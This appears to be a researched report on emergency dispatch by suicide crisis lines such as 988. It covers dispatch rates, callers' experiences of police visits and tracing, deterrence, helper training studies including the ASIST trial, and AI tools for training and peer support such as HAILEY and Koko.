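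These figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Centres reported dispatches and imminent-risk calls as separate totals, so nobody can check that every dispatch was for an imminent-risk call. The number of ordinary centres reporting data fell from 92 to 20 over the period, and those that kept reporting may differ from those that stopped. When a centre filed two conflicting reports for the same month, Drapeau kept the one with the higher imminent-risk counts. Most of the data also predate the switch to 988.

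Critics cite much higher rates. Mad in America reported on a survey of 3.5 million crisis line contacts in 2022 by NRI, a research institute linked to the state mental health agencies. Of those contacts, 3.6% led to a police dispatch and 1.9% to an ambulance, while helpers transferred another 2.3% to 911. Mad in America added these figures to get 7.8% and concluded that the rate of intervention had nearly quadrupled. The total is too weak to support that claim, because about half of the contacts went to centres outside the 988 network and some of the people transferred to 911 may never have received a visit.

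In the survey, police went out on more than 17% of contacts in one state and on fewer than 2% in many others. A few states with such high rates can raise a national average a great deal. NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes and Information Technology, 2025* (2025) instead reports a median of 1% of contacts leading to a police dispatch. This lower figure may reflect a real fall, or just the use of a median to summarise very uneven data.

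The rate of emergency dispatch can vary widely depending on which calls are counted. At a New Mexico centre, police or ambulances intervened on 3.5% of all calls in 2023, according to Mad in America. Among callers who talked mainly about suicidal feelings, staff contacted 911 or the police in 15.1% of cases. The article treats all of these as coercive, though some callers may have agreed to staff contacting emergency services.

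### How many dispatches this implies

988 has often received about 700,000 contacts a month since late 2025, by KFF's count. If 2.0% of contacts led to a dispatch, there would be 14,000 dispatches a month, or about 168,000 a year. If 0.8% of contacts led to a dispatch without consent, those would make up roughly 70,000 of the yearly total.

These totals assume that texts and chats lead to dispatches as often as phone calls do. Texts and chats make up about a third of all contacts since the launch, and excluding them would lower the monthly figure to about 9,500. Excluding them may be a mistake, because Gould (2021), in *Building 988*, reports that almost 84% of people who used the Lifeline's chat service had current or recent suicidal thoughts, compared with an estimated 23% of phone callers. People on chat may be harder to find, though. The true number of dispatches is probably in the low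 hundreds of thousands a year or somewhat below, but no published count confirms this.

It is also unclear how many of these visits involve the police. CBS News pointed out that Vibrant's data combine police with paramedics and other emergency responders.

### How uncertain the judgement is

All the rates for callers at imminent risk depend on which callers the helper puts in that group. Drapeau concedes that the Lifeline's definition may be too imprecise, since it does not specify how soon "imminent" is.

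Helpers in Britain have the same difficulty. Williams, Kloess and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing and Responding to Suicide Risk in Children and Young People*, interviewed 13 staff members from three UK helplines and online counselling services and found no firm consensus on what "imminent" meant. Most settled on something like a suicide plan with a specific time attached, but services differed on self-harm. Some did not treat it as an immediate suicide risk, while at another it depended on how badly hurt the person sounded. One staff member asked young people to rate their intention from 1 to 10 "right now", and another described "a certain amount of kind of a sensing of how risky it feels".

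Staff also differed on what to do after making that judgement. One service put a person's wish to be left alone ahead of the procedure for keeping them safe. Elsewhere, staff might listen for some time before deciding, because calling the police too soon could destroy a young person's trust. Several doubted that the police were the right people to send, and one called them "quite a blunt instrument" but knew of nothing better. The thirteen people interviewed cannot represent all British helplines, and what they said they do may differ from what they do on a call. Still, the interviews show that experienced people can work without a shared definition.

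Software might seem to offer more consistent judgement. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,309 chats with suicidal people at Sahar, an Israeli online crisis line. In 312 of them, the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had decided during the conversation that the risk was imminent and had brought in the police or a child protection bureau.

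The researchers listed phrases for 38 psychological categories, such as loneliness, pain tolerance and having a specific plan. Their program counted how often phrases from each list appeared in a chat. A logistic regression, a standard statistical model, then used the counts to estimate whether the chat was one of the 312.

The results were modest. Given one escalated chat and one other suicidal chat, both picked at random, the model would rank the escalated one higher 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It found 49.2% of the escalated chats, and staff had escalated 46.7% of the chats it flagged. On a general chatbot, where such conversations are much rarer, a far larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

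Talk of a specific plan and intent was the strongest sign that a chat had been escalated. Phrases about depression and emotional pain were signs that it had not, because they were more typical of people with lasting suicidal thoughts but no immediate plan. These results make sense, but they are partly circular, since Sahar's procedures tell volunteers to bring the supervisor any chat in which someone has a plan and intends to carry it out. As Levi-Belz and colleagues acknowledge, the model may have learned the rule that produced its training data.

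The bigger problem is that the model learned to predict the decision to escalate, because the researchers had no record of who later attempted suicide. Someone who was in no danger is labelled as at imminent risk if a volunteer called the police, while someone who attempted suicide an hour after a chat that nobody escalated is labelled as not at imminent risk. A detector trained this way would imitate the helpers' judgement, including their mistakes, and a better score would only mean that it imitated them more closely.

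That judgement is at least fairly stable within one service. Three psychologists reread 600 Sahar chats without seeing the volunteers' labels and sorted them into not suicidal, generally suicidal and at imminent risk. Their agreement with the volunteers was 0.731 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But people who share the same ideas about suicide can agree and still be wrong about who will attempt it.

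### What happened afterwards

Crisis lines often do not learn what a dispatch led to. In the study of calls about someone else, Gould and colleagues asked the centres what they knew. Of the 45 cases in which a helper had contacted emergency services, the centre knew that responders had gone out in 36 and that they had found the person in 20. It knew of ten people taken to a hospital and one admission. In 52 of the 57 cases in which the worried caller had contacted emergency services, the centre did not know whether anyone had gone out. By then, the Lifeline had for years required its centres to check that help had arrived.

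Neither study by Gould's group followed up with anyone after the call. The researchers saw no ethical or practical way to ask for consent during a suicidal crisis, so they collected no names and could not check whether the helper had judged the risk correctly. In 2021, Gould still listed the outcomes of different types of dispatch, and whether they vary by race, ethnicity and gender, as questions for future research.

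Official monitoring mostly covers things other than emergency dispatch. The GAO reports that the federal agency overseeing 988 judges the service's capacity by how many contacts it receives, how many are answered and how quickly. Only 34 states require crisis contact centres to report on their operations and outcomes, according to NRI's *Behavioral Health Crisis System Outcomes* (2026).

Even if we knew what happened to each person, we would need a comparison group to tell whether dispatch helped. If 95 of 100 people were alive a month after a dispatch, the dispatches might have saved many of them or none. National trends don't separate the effect of dispatches from the effect of the conversations. KFF cites a study that found about 11% fewer suicide deaths than expected among people aged 15 to 34 in the years after 988 began. Even if 988 caused the whole difference, the conversations alone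 might account for it.

Callers at one centre usually reach whichever helper is free, and helpers differ widely in how readily they dispatch emergency services. Researchers may therefore be able to compare later deaths and hospital visits among callers who, by chance, reached a helper who dispatches readily and those who reached one who dispatches less readily. They would have to link call records to medical and death records, which many callers would see as a breach of the confidentiality they were promised. They would also need a very large number of calls, because most callers survive, even those at imminent risk.

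## What callers say about dispatch, confidentiality and trust

Crisis lines seldom learn what a dispatch led to, so most of the evidence on what a dispatch is like comes from callers. Their accounts conflict. In one study, nearly every suicidal caller said the call had helped, but in surveys by critics of the 988 Lifeline, people describe lying to helpers or giving up on crisis lines. Both sets of accounts may be accurate, because the studies reached very different people.

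### Callers who felt helped

Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 adults an average of 13 days after they had phoned one of 12 US centres while suicidal in 2020 or 2021. Of these, 97.7% said that the call had helped them and 88.1% that it had stopped them from killing themselves, at least a little. Only three said that it had made things worse. Just over half had attempted suicide before the call, and about as many had been at least somewhat likely to act on their suicidal thoughts. By the time of the interview, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts again.

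The study cannot show what callers think of dispatch, because helpers did not invite anyone who needed emergency services. Helpers also chose whom to invite and asked at the end of the call, which left out anyone who had hung up. They invited 1,169 callers, and 900 agreed to hear from the researchers. The researchers selected 642 of those and interviewed 437. The federal government funded the study through Vibrant, which runs the Lifeline and employs one of the study's authors.

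We can estimate how much the missing dispatches matter. The Lifeline has said about 2% of its calls involve emergency services and 23% of callers have suicidal thoughts. If every dispatch went to a suicidal caller, about 9% of suicidal callers would have had one. Even if all of that 9% said the call did not help, the share of suicidal callers who felt helped would fall only from 97.7% to about 89%.

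The effect of letting helpers choose whom to invite is harder to estimate. In automated surveys of the Lifeline's chat service, a smaller share of suicidal users, about two-thirds, said the chat had helped. Gould and colleagues suggest that how researchers collected the answers may partly explain such gaps. People may be more polite to an interviewer than on a form, or chat may help less.

### People who received a dispatch

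Trans Lifeline based its 2024 report on its Safe Hotlines survey of 210 people and on interviews with 26 people. Participants were adults who had been through a mental health crisis or serious distress in the US in the previous five years. The researchers first shared the survey by email, text and social media. After finding that 58% of the responses were fraudulent, they shared it only through people they knew. They also set quotas for people of colour and people who had used a crisis line, and gave each participant a $40 gift card. Of the participants, 53% were trans and 56% were people of colour. Trans Lifeline expects dispatch to harm these groups most, so the survey's percentages do not apply to callers in general.

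Even in this sample, 64% of the 86 people who had spoken to a crisis line helper found the line helpful, and 21% found it unhelpful.

Seventeen of the 86 had received an emergency response. Eleven had consented to it, five had not, and one was unsure. Eleven of the 17 called the response helpful and 12 called it harmful, so at least six called it both.

Five people rated the response "very unhelpful", and five reported a trauma reaction, such as flashbacks or disturbed sleep. Trans Lifeline does not link these answers to consent, but the five people who had not consented probably gave both, because all three counts match in the whole sample and in each of the four subgroups the report lists. If so, consent greatly affected how people felt about the response, though five people are too few to show how often this happens.

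The interviews give more detail about the harm. One caller was still on the phone when the sirens started and only then realised that the helper had sent someone. Others described officers who pointed weapons at them or tackled them, and one reported a sexual assault by an officer. A Black trans participant refused to let a white officer in for fear of being shot, and said the police then offered a choice of going to hospital voluntarily or by force.

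Participants also described problems with hospitalization. One was officially a voluntary patient, but whenever they asked what would happen if they refused something, they were told that staff would sedate them. Another lost a job, moved back in with their mother and was still unemployed when interviewed. A third had begged the police not to take them, because if they missed a shift they might be unable to pay rent and then become homeless.

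Trans Lifeline goes further and argues that hospital stays can raise the risk of suicide, citing studies in which the risk peaks just after discharge. This is weak evidence, since hospitals admit people who are already in great danger. Trans Lifeline also cites a link between feeling coerced at admission and later suicide attempts. This is more relevant, but staff may use more coercion with the patients who are most unwell.

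How responders behave probably matters, as does whether they come. *Service users' perspectives on acute, outreach and outpatient psychiatric crisis interventions* reports interviews with 25 people in Bremen, Germany, who had recently dealt with a crisis team. The police were involved in eight of these cases. The interviewees valued calm listening, clear explanations and a say in the decision. Confrontation or too little information distressed them.

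### The people missing from both kinds of study

The best testimony for the 988 Lifeline's policy would come from callers who refused a dispatch, received one anyway and were later glad of it. The Trans Lifeline report quotes no such callers, and the interviews by Gould and colleagues excluded them. They may well exist, but they have little reason to answer a survey by a group that campaigns against police visits, and the crisis line has often lost touch with them by the time they feel glad.

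Campaign surveys tend to attract callers who were harmed, while follow-up interviews tend to attract those willing to stay on the line and talk to researchers afterwards. Neither includes callers who died, whether because a helper accepted their refusal of help or because a dispatch went badly.

People who never call are even harder to reach, and follow-up interviews cannot include them. The Safe Hotlines survey included 124 people who had not spoken to a helper in the previous five years, but it found them through the same networks as its other respondents. A survey of the general public could do better if it asked people who had recently been suicidal whether they had considered a crisis line and, if they had not contacted one, why.

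### What callers think they have been promised

Mad in America ran a separate survey during 2022 and later gave the results to the Safe Hotlines researchers. The 43 respondents had all used a US crisis line and answered an open invitation on Mad in America's website. Mad in America asked them what crisis lines mean by "confidential and anonymous". Twenty-two thought the line could not share their data with outsiders, and 19 thought it could not or would not trace them. Only five mentioned exceptions, and they were unsure what these were. Mad in America also asked what might count as the "extreme circumstances" in which a line sends police, and received almost as many combinations of answers as there were respondents.

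Many people in this small group expected more privacy than the 988 Lifeline offers, even though the group is unusually suspicious of crisis lines. People who have never read criticism of crisis lines may well expect even more.

The 988 Lifeline did little to correct callers' misunderstandings about confidentiality. According to Trans Lifeline, its chat service asked people to accept terms but let them do so without opening them. In those terms, the service reserved the right to give personal information to the authorities "at our sole discretion" but did not explain that a helper might send someone to them without their consent. About 70% of participants in the Safe Hotlines survey wanted crisis lines to always be open about their use of emergency services.

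Some of the Lifeline's own advisers had asked for the same thing. Its Lived Experience Committee consists of people who have survived suicide attempts, people who have used crisis lines, and relatives. In August 2020, four of its members met the professionals who set the network's standards, according to minutes that Mad in America obtained through a freedom of information request. The four accepted that the aim was to keep people safe, but called "active rescue" a euphemism. They warned about police violence against Black and brown callers, about medical bills, and that a visit to a child could worsen family conflicts. They also said that the risk of being traced could deter people from contacting the Lifeline, and they recommended removing the police entirely.

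According to the minutes, a crisis centre in Houston began calling police dispatch "sending law enforcement" and taught its helpers about the risks. Its police dispatches immediately fell by 65%. The minutes do not show whether more callers came to harm afterwards, or how much of the drop was due to the new name rather than the teaching. Such a quick drop suggests that many of the earlier dispatches were made out of habit.

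The professionals promised training on the harms of dispatch and closer checks on whether each dispatch had been appropriate. The later policies included both, but they did not remove the police or use Houston's plain wording.

Callers could judge the risk better if crisis lines published their dispatch numbers. In 2022 and 2023, Trans Lifeline filed freedom of information requests with SAMHSA, which oversees 988. The agency sent partial answers in July 2024 but included nothing on dispatches. According to the report, Vibrant offered to send data but never did, although Vibrant's research director published figures on consent the same year.

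Only one organisation in the 988 network completed the researchers' form. This was the Trevor Project, a crisis line for LGBTQ+ young people:

| Trevor Project | Calls answered | At imminent risk | Emergency services sent | Of these, without consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,292 | 548 | 65 | 35 |
| 2021 | 84,257 | 1,219 | 143 | 83 |
| January to October 2022 | 127,599 | 1,427 | 316 | 152 |

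Over the whole period, the Trevor Project sent emergency services in response to about 0.2% of its calls, a tenth of the rate that Vibrant recorded across its centres. For imminent-risk calls, the rate was about 16%, compared with 59% at those centres. Young callers may be harder to find, and the Trevor Project's helpers may apply the term "imminent risk" differently. Nobody has published what happened to the callers who were not sent help, so the lower rate could reflect better judgement or missed emergencies.

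### Routing a call and tracing a caller

A crisis line needs a caller's approximate location to connect them to a nearby centre, and an address to send an ambulance. Vibrant asked for both at once, and people arguing over location have often confused the two.

For years, the Lifeline routed phone calls by area code, which misdirected people who had moved and kept their number. Mad in America reported that about a fifth of US mobile phones have an area code that does not match where the owner lives or works. A caller in Virginia with a Texas number would reach a helper in Texas who knew nothing about services in Virginia.

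Tracing is a separate procedure, which Trans Lifeline describes. After a helper decides that a caller is at imminent risk, a supervisor gives the 911 emergency service the caller's number or internet address and any other identifying information. For a mobile phone, the 911 operator asks the phone company for the location, usually with police approval. The company can switch the phone into an emergency mode that turns on its GPS, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, even if the owner had turned them off. The location should be accurate to within 50 metres. The whole process can take from 15 minutes to several hours.

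The delay was Vibrant's best argument for a faster system. Vibrant asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, to give 988 centres the precise location of every caller automatically. Mad in America reported that at an FCC forum in May 2022, the Lifeline's director, John Draper, spoke of callers who were losing consciousness and would die. Vibrant and its allies also argued that centres might rely less on the police if they controlled the tracing.

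But the Lifeline was tracing only about 2% of its calls, and Vibrant's proposal would also have revealed the exact location of callers in the other 98%. One speaker at the forum warned that a state could use a trans girl's location against her parents. Keris Myrick, a mental health advocate, described calling for help and ending up in handcuffs. After hearing such objections, a T-Mobile manager called the plan "draconian" and asked for a slower approach.

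The American Civil Liberties Union supported sending callers to the right centre. Its lawyer Susan Mizner told Mad in America that "routing the call doesn't require geolocation to three meters". The alternative to geolocation is georouting, which uses the nearest phone mast to choose a centre and does not pass on a precise location. In May 2024 the FCC proposed making phone companies provide georouting, and 988 now routes phone calls by approximate location.

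Georouting spares most callers from revealing their address, but it does not settle the argument about dispatch, since a centre can still ask 911 for a trace. AI companies can also separate the location needed for a referral from the location needed for a dispatch. A chatbot needs only a user's country, or perhaps region, to show the right crisis line number. The company would need a precise address only for a dispatch.

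### Has anyone measured deterrence?

Researchers have recorded many reports of people being deterred from contacting crisis lines or speaking openly to them, but none of this research measures how many people stay away or stay silent as a result. In the Safe Hotlines survey, 75 of the 210 participants said they were unlikely to contact a crisis line in future. In this group, 88% did not want to deal with emergency responders, including police, 80% did not want to end up in a psychiatric hospital, and 61% did not want anyone to locate them without permission. Only 35% were reluctant to share their problems with a stranger. Participants could choose several reasons, so the survey cannot show which of them would have changed their minds if only police involvement had been removed.

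Trans Lifeline also asked the 86 people who had spoken to a helper whether they would feel comfortable revealing how suicidal they were if they knew that 911 could trace them. Fifty-four of them, or 63%, said no. The figure was 76% among trans participants and about 41% among other participants, so a sample with fewer trans people would have produced a lower overall figure. The question was also hypothetical. In the same group, 55% said they would definitely or probably use a crisis line again.

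The interviews are more convincing on this point because people describe things they have already done. One participant always denies being a danger to themselves, even when actively suicidal, but tries to sound distressed enough to keep the helper's attention. Another hung up whenever a helper asked about location. A third got an internet phone number that hides the caller's identity after an unwanted police visit. When a caller answers "no" to the question about suicide, the answer may therefore reflect what they think is safe to admit.

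Fear of one crisis line can spread to others. One respondent to Mad in America's survey no longer trusted any crisis line, including Trans Lifeline, which does not send help without the caller's consent. Other lines have tried to win back people who feel this way. Call BlackLine, which supports Black people and other people of colour, has a policy of not calling the police, according to the Vera Institute of Justice, a US criminal justice reform organisation.

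This evidence is enough to conclude that the possibility of dispatch deters some people, but not to say whether it affects one caller in 100 or one in three. A crisis line could measure part of the effect by showing a plain warning about dispatch to a random half of the people who open a chat, then comparing how many in each half continue and how many disclose suicidal thoughts. The test would miss people who never open the chat, but it would provide an estimate where there is now only a guess. A chatbot company could run a similar test on far more people.

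### Why people tell a chatbot instead

Studies of people who confide in chatbots point mainly to a different fear, that of being judged. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), researchers asked people about using AI during a mental health crisis. A third said they had turned to it because they feared judgment from those they might otherwise have told. Some meant people in general, and others meant family and friends. Many used the chatbot to vent, and one respondent had told it "all of my anxious thoughts".

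*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), which combines a survey with Reddit posts, reports a similar pattern. The most common reasons for choosing AI over a person concerned the personal consequences of telling someone. Worry about judgement or misunderstanding came next, at 53.0%, well ahead of being unable to afford help (30.7%) or having to wait for it (29.2%). The survey offered more answer options about relationships than about access, which may have skewed the results. But most participants were already in treatment, so many took some of their distress to a chatbot even though they had access to a professional.

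Fear of the police or hospital may be among their reasons, but these findings do not establish that. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* mentions both fears only to say that its results fit earlier research on why people avoid professionals. The findings also do not show that chatbot users are indifferent to dispatch, since some may never have considered that a chatbot company could send anyone.

Crisis lines and chatbots may also attract people for some of the same reasons. In the Safe Hotlines survey, 52% of participants who were likely to contact a crisis line wanted someone anonymous to talk to without judgement. A crisis line number may help a chatbot user who doesn't know the service exists, but it may do little for someone who chose the chatbot to avoid talking to a person. An alert to a trusted contact could involve someone whose judgement the user fears, though the user will have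 chosen that contact.

The stakes are highest for people with no other support. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 16.3% of participants said AI was their only support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. It is unclear from the study whether AI had replaced other support or filled a gap. Either way, if fear of escalation made these people stop confiding in a chatbot, they might not tell anyone.

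## How helpers are trained and what studies of training found

Crisis lines largely agree on what helpers should learn, such as listening without judgement and talking openly about suicide, but they disagree about how long this takes. Training ranges from 15 hours to well over 100, and research has not settled how much is needed.

### From application to first shifts

Crisis Text Line has one of the shorter courses. Applicants must be at least 18 and live in the US, according to the organization's *The Life-Changing Impact of Volunteering*. Training takes about 15 hours, which volunteers can spread over three weeks. They work online at their own pace through videos, quizzes and role-plays, then start answering texters from home. An earlier version of the course also included observation shifts.

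WHO says initial training usually lasts at least 20 hours. Crisis Text Line supplements training with the live supervision described earlier. Its job notice *Crisis Counselor Supervisor Bilingual (Part-Time)* (2026) lists at least three years of crisis work beyond volunteering as a qualification for supervisors. Supervisors also carry out any "active rescue", so a new volunteer does not have to arrange one alone. Another team helps volunteers debrief after difficult conversations.

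The Samaritans take longer to choose and prepare people. At North London Samaritans, two experienced volunteers interview each applicant. Trainees then spend about four hours a week in training for eight or nine weeks, or about 32 to 36 hours in all. At a final "Skills Day", trainers check that they are ready. Samaritans branches do not accept serving police officers as listening volunteers, because their duty to report crimes might conflict with the organisation's policies.

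New Samaritans work their first shifts with a mentor. The Press and Journal, a Scottish newspaper, described a trainee in Aberdeen whose mentor listened to her calls for six shifts and could help only by jotting down notes. Experienced volunteers stay on hand afterwards, and everyone returns for more training several times a year.

Lifeline Australia asks for much more. Its *Phone crisis supporters* sets out 75 hours of training, 20 to 25 hours of coached shifts and an 80-hour internship, which together take more than a year. According to its *Crisis Supporter Workplace Training Course Prospectus 2026* (2026), assessors test students in role-plays, and anyone who fails has two more attempts. In the prospectus, Lifeline also urges people who cannot yet separate their own troubles from a caller's to apply later.

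Training varies among the 988 Lifeline's independent centres. CrisisCrowd, which surveyed Lifeline helpers in 2023, found that some had heard dozens of real calls or chats during training, while others had trained for two weeks or less without hearing any.

### What researchers heard on the calls

Brian Mishara's team silently monitored US crisis line calls in 2003 and 2004 and found that helpers can ignore a procedure they learned in training. The suicide attempts described earlier were a small part of what the team heard.

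For *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), researchers developed models of good practice from published research and surveys of crisis centres, then rated helpers' behaviour against them. Helpers mainly used two styles: active listening and collaborative problem-solving, in which the helper and caller look for a solution together. The quality of help varied greatly between centres.

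*Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) gives detailed results for 1,431 crisis calls to 14 centres. Helpers never asked 723 of these callers about suicide. They knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had chosen a means, but asked only 30 of them whether an attempt was in progress. The centres' directors had told helpers to do better than this, so a researcher who read only the centres' procedures would have misjudged what callers received.

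Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020) note in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* that 15.6% of the calls fell below the researchers' minimum standards, for instance because the helper showed no empathy or respect. In four cases, the helper told the caller to go ahead and die by suicide.

Another study of the time suggests that helpers can miss suicidal callers when they don't ask about suicide. Researchers phoned back 801 people whom crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Joiner and colleagues report that 52 of them said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they first called, and 27 of those 52 said they had told the helper. People may misremember a call made in distress, but if even half of those 27 were right, helpers also missed suicidal thoughts that callers had told them about.

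Mishara's team listened to calls and judged that 48.7% of callers had become less helpless by the end and 40% had become more hopeful. Hoffberg and colleagues report that callers improved more when helpers were supportive and made good contact, and hung up less often when helpers showed empathy and respect. WHO takes the results to mean that suicidal callers can benefit more from problem-solving combined with respectful listening than from listening alone.

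This is some evidence against the Samaritans' less directive style, but not decisive evidence, because nobody assigned callers to a style, and a helper may find it easier to solve problems with a caller who is already calming down. The same problem applies to empathy, since it is easier to be warm to a friendly caller than to one who is shouting.

The missed questions led the Lifeline to write its first standards for assessing suicide risk, which introduced the four topics its helpers still cover: desire, intent, capability and buffers. Joiner and colleagues explain that helpers need all four because a wish to die is common among distressed callers and is, by itself, a weak sign of immediate danger. Signs of capability, such as earlier attempts or a specific plan, are more closely linked to later death by suicide.

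Practice seems to have improved, though not everywhere. In 2014 a team from RAND, a US research organisation, listened to 241 calls at ten California crisis lines. Hoffberg and colleagues report that helpers at centres in the Lifeline network asked about current suicidal thoughts on 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. Helpers asked about past attempts on only 27% of calls at Lifeline centres and 10% at the others. Centres that join a national network may have been better to begin with, so the network's standards may not explain the whole difference. RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* also found that the share of callers at risk of suicide ranged from 3% to 57% between centres, which makes the centres hard to compare.

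### Should volunteers do this work?

Crisis lines began with volunteers, but many US lines later moved to paid staff. Pratt (2012), in a University of Pittsburgh thesis, describes this as a decade of professionalisation that brought clearer best practices. One argument for professionalisation is that a hospital would not let someone with 15 hours of training take charge of a suicidal patient. Some of the Australian men quoted in *I Called When I Was at My Lowest* also doubted that helpline workers had the skill or qualifications to help them.

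Studies comparing the two groups do not support this worry. *Comparison of the effects of telephone suicide prevention help by volunteers*, by Mishara, Daigle and colleagues, reanalysed the 1,431 US calls to compare centres staffed by volunteers with those staffed by paid professionals. The volunteer centres assessed risk more often, showed more empathy and respect, and had better call outcomes. The researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the centres may have differed in many other ways, including who called them.

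Their second study is a fairer test because it compared 90 volunteers with 39 paid staff at five centres in Quebec. The team listened to 1,206 calls and found no significant difference in outcomes. But the paid staff did not need advanced professional degrees, so the study cannot show how volunteers compare with psychologists.

Experience made more difference. Hoffberg and colleagues report that suicide risk rose during 5.4% of calls answered by Quebec helpers with more than 140 hours on the phones, compared with 12.2% for those with less. Helpers may improve with practice, or the weaker ones may quit before they reach 140 hours. At the eight US centres described earlier, helpers who worked longer hours sent emergency services without consent less often, which also fits with experience mattering.

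If the Quebec threshold applied to Crisis Text Line, a volunteer working four hours a week would take 35 weeks to reach it. Those 140 hours are 70% of the 200 that volunteers promise, so people who had not yet reached the more effective level would do most of the line's work. The threshold comes from phone calls in another country and may not hold for texts. But it suggests that the dispute over qualifications is partly misplaced, and that crisis lines might gain more by keeping volunteers longer and watching them closely at the start.

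### The ASIST trial

The best evidence on training comes from a trial of Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training (ASIST), a 14-hour course sold by LivingWorks. The course teaches helpers to explore a caller's reasons for living and dying before agreeing on a way to stay safe. Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of crisis lines, of which only two were randomised trials, and considered the ASIST trial much stronger than the other.

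Madelyn Gould's team published the trial in 2013. They randomly assigned 17 Lifeline centres to receive ASIST earlier or later, so that centres still waiting could serve as a comparison. Every centre eventually got the course, and all the helpers had already completed their centre's usual training. The trial therefore tested whether ASIST adds anything to the usual training, not whether it is better than no training.

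Monitors listened to 1,507 calls in 2008 and 2009 and rated the caller's mood and the helper's behaviour. According to LivingWorks (2023), the monitors did not know which training a helper had received, and the helpers did not know that anyone was listening. A monitor who knew ASIST might still have recognised its distinctive questions.

| What the trial looked at | Result with ASIST |
|---|---|
| Callers' state by the end of the call | Less depressed, less suicidal, less overwhelmed and more hopeful |
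| Helpers' use of ASIST's main techniques | Longer calls; more discussion of reasons for living, ambivalence about dying, and support from friends and family |
| Helpers' questions about plans, preparations, intent and past attempts | No detectable improvement |
| Helpers' empathy, rapport and willingness to let callers talk | No detectable improvement |
| Suicide attempts or deaths after the call | Not measured |

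The largest effect on callers was on suicidal feelings. Hoffberg and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.74, meaning the odds of a caller seeming less suicidal were 74% higher with an ASIST-trained helper than with other helpers. If, hypothetically, 40 in 100 callers would have improved with other helpers, about 54 would have improved with ASIST-trained ones. An effect of this size would be well worth a two-day course.

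The reason callers improved is less clear. LivingWorks argues that ordinary training already covered the skills that did not change, and that ASIST's distinctive techniques caused the improvement. Gould's team linked some of those techniques to better outcomes, but this does not prove that the techniques caused them, because callers who already feel better may be more willing to discuss their reasons for living. The randomised comparison is stronger evidence for the course as a whole than for any one part of it.

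LivingWorks also claims more than the trial can support. It says that the good, neutral and worrying results all support the newer version of its training, ASIST 11. The trial did not test that version, and it is a weak test of ASIST 11 if any result would count in its favor.

The course also didn't fix the fault that Mishara's team had found. *ASIST's Impact on Crisis Center Counselors* (2014), from the US Suicide Prevention Resource Center, reports that both groups of helpers too often left out parts of the risk assessment. LivingWorks replies that risk assessment did not correlate with callers' outcomes. That may be true of a caller's mood at the end of a call, but helpers ask these questions mainly to find out who may be about to die, and a mood rating would not measure that benefit.

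### Simulated callers and scored empathy

Role-play takes up trainers' time because someone has to play the caller. In 2021 the Trevor Project began using a simulator it had built with help from Google. Trainees typed to "Riley", a fictional teenager from North Carolina who felt anxious and depressed. Developers trained the simulator's language model on transcripts of earlier role-plays, so it did not need real callers' conversations. Trainees could practise at any hour and make mistakes without hurting anyone.

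Practice alone may not teach much, though. In *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025), Louie and colleagues had 94 novice counsellors chat with simulated clients and randomly assigned some to also receive AI feedback on their replies. Those who got feedback improved at asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said, while those who only practised did not improve, and their empathy got worse. The study measured skill with simulated clients, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to a real call.

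Feedback requires telling good replies from bad ones, and software is still poor at parts of this. In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tried to detect empathy from the sound of helpers' voices on 57 calls to an Australian suicide helpline. Two people with helpline experience rated short segments for empathy. Given one high-empathy and one low-empathy sample, the best model would rank them correctly 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

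Another of their models classified 75% of samples correctly, but about 77% of the rated segments belonged to the larger class, so a program that always guessed that class would probably have done about as well. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the larger class was high or low empathy. Such a system is not yet reliable enough to advise trainees on tone. Models that also use the words spoken would probably do better, as Sanjeewa and colleagues suggest.

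In the ASIST trial, callers improved even though helpers' rated empathy did not, so a tool that trained helpers only to raise their empathy scores could miss some of what helps callers.

### AI suggestions on TalkLife and Koko

AI can also help while someone is writing to a real person. Sharma and colleagues tested this in *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations* (2023), with 300 users of TalkLife, a site where people post about their distress and others reply. Half wrote replies on their own. The other half could ask a program called HAILEY to suggest phrases to add to their reply or replace parts of it, and could accept, edit or ignore the suggestions.

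Replies written with HAILEY scored 19.6% higher for empathy on average. The gain was 38.9% among people who said they found it hard to give support. However, the scores came from software, and the researchers had trained HAILEY's underlying model to raise that kind of score. More reassuringly, people in a separate comparison preferred the replies written with AI about 47% of the time and those written without it about 37% of the time.

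The trial took place outside the live site, and the people who wrote the posts never received the replies. The researchers also removed posts about suicide and self-harm. These precautions were sensible, but they mean the trial cannot show whether anyone in distress felt better or whether the suggestions would be safe on a crisis line.

Koko, a nonprofit peer support service, sent real users messages drafted by GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter in January 2023 that about 4,000 people had received them. Volunteers could send the drafts as they were or edit them first. Morris reported that recipients rated these messages higher than messages written by people alone and that response times halved. Koko still withdrew the feature, and Morris wrote that "simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

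Many readers took the posts to mean that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that helpers had chosen to use the feature and that the messages carried a note saying a bot had helped write them. If so, Koko did not hide the AI, but this answers only part of the objection. Recipients would have learned about the AI only after the message arrived, and the note would not have let them decide whether to take part in a test. The feature's use did resemble a test, since Morris had reported the ratings with a significance test, much as a researcher would.

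US rules on research with human subjects mostly bind institutions that receive federal research money, so Koko may have had no legal duty to seek an ethics review. It could still have asked people before they posted whether they would accept a reply drafted with AI. Asking would have taken little effort, and anyone who refused could have received a reply written by a person, as usual.

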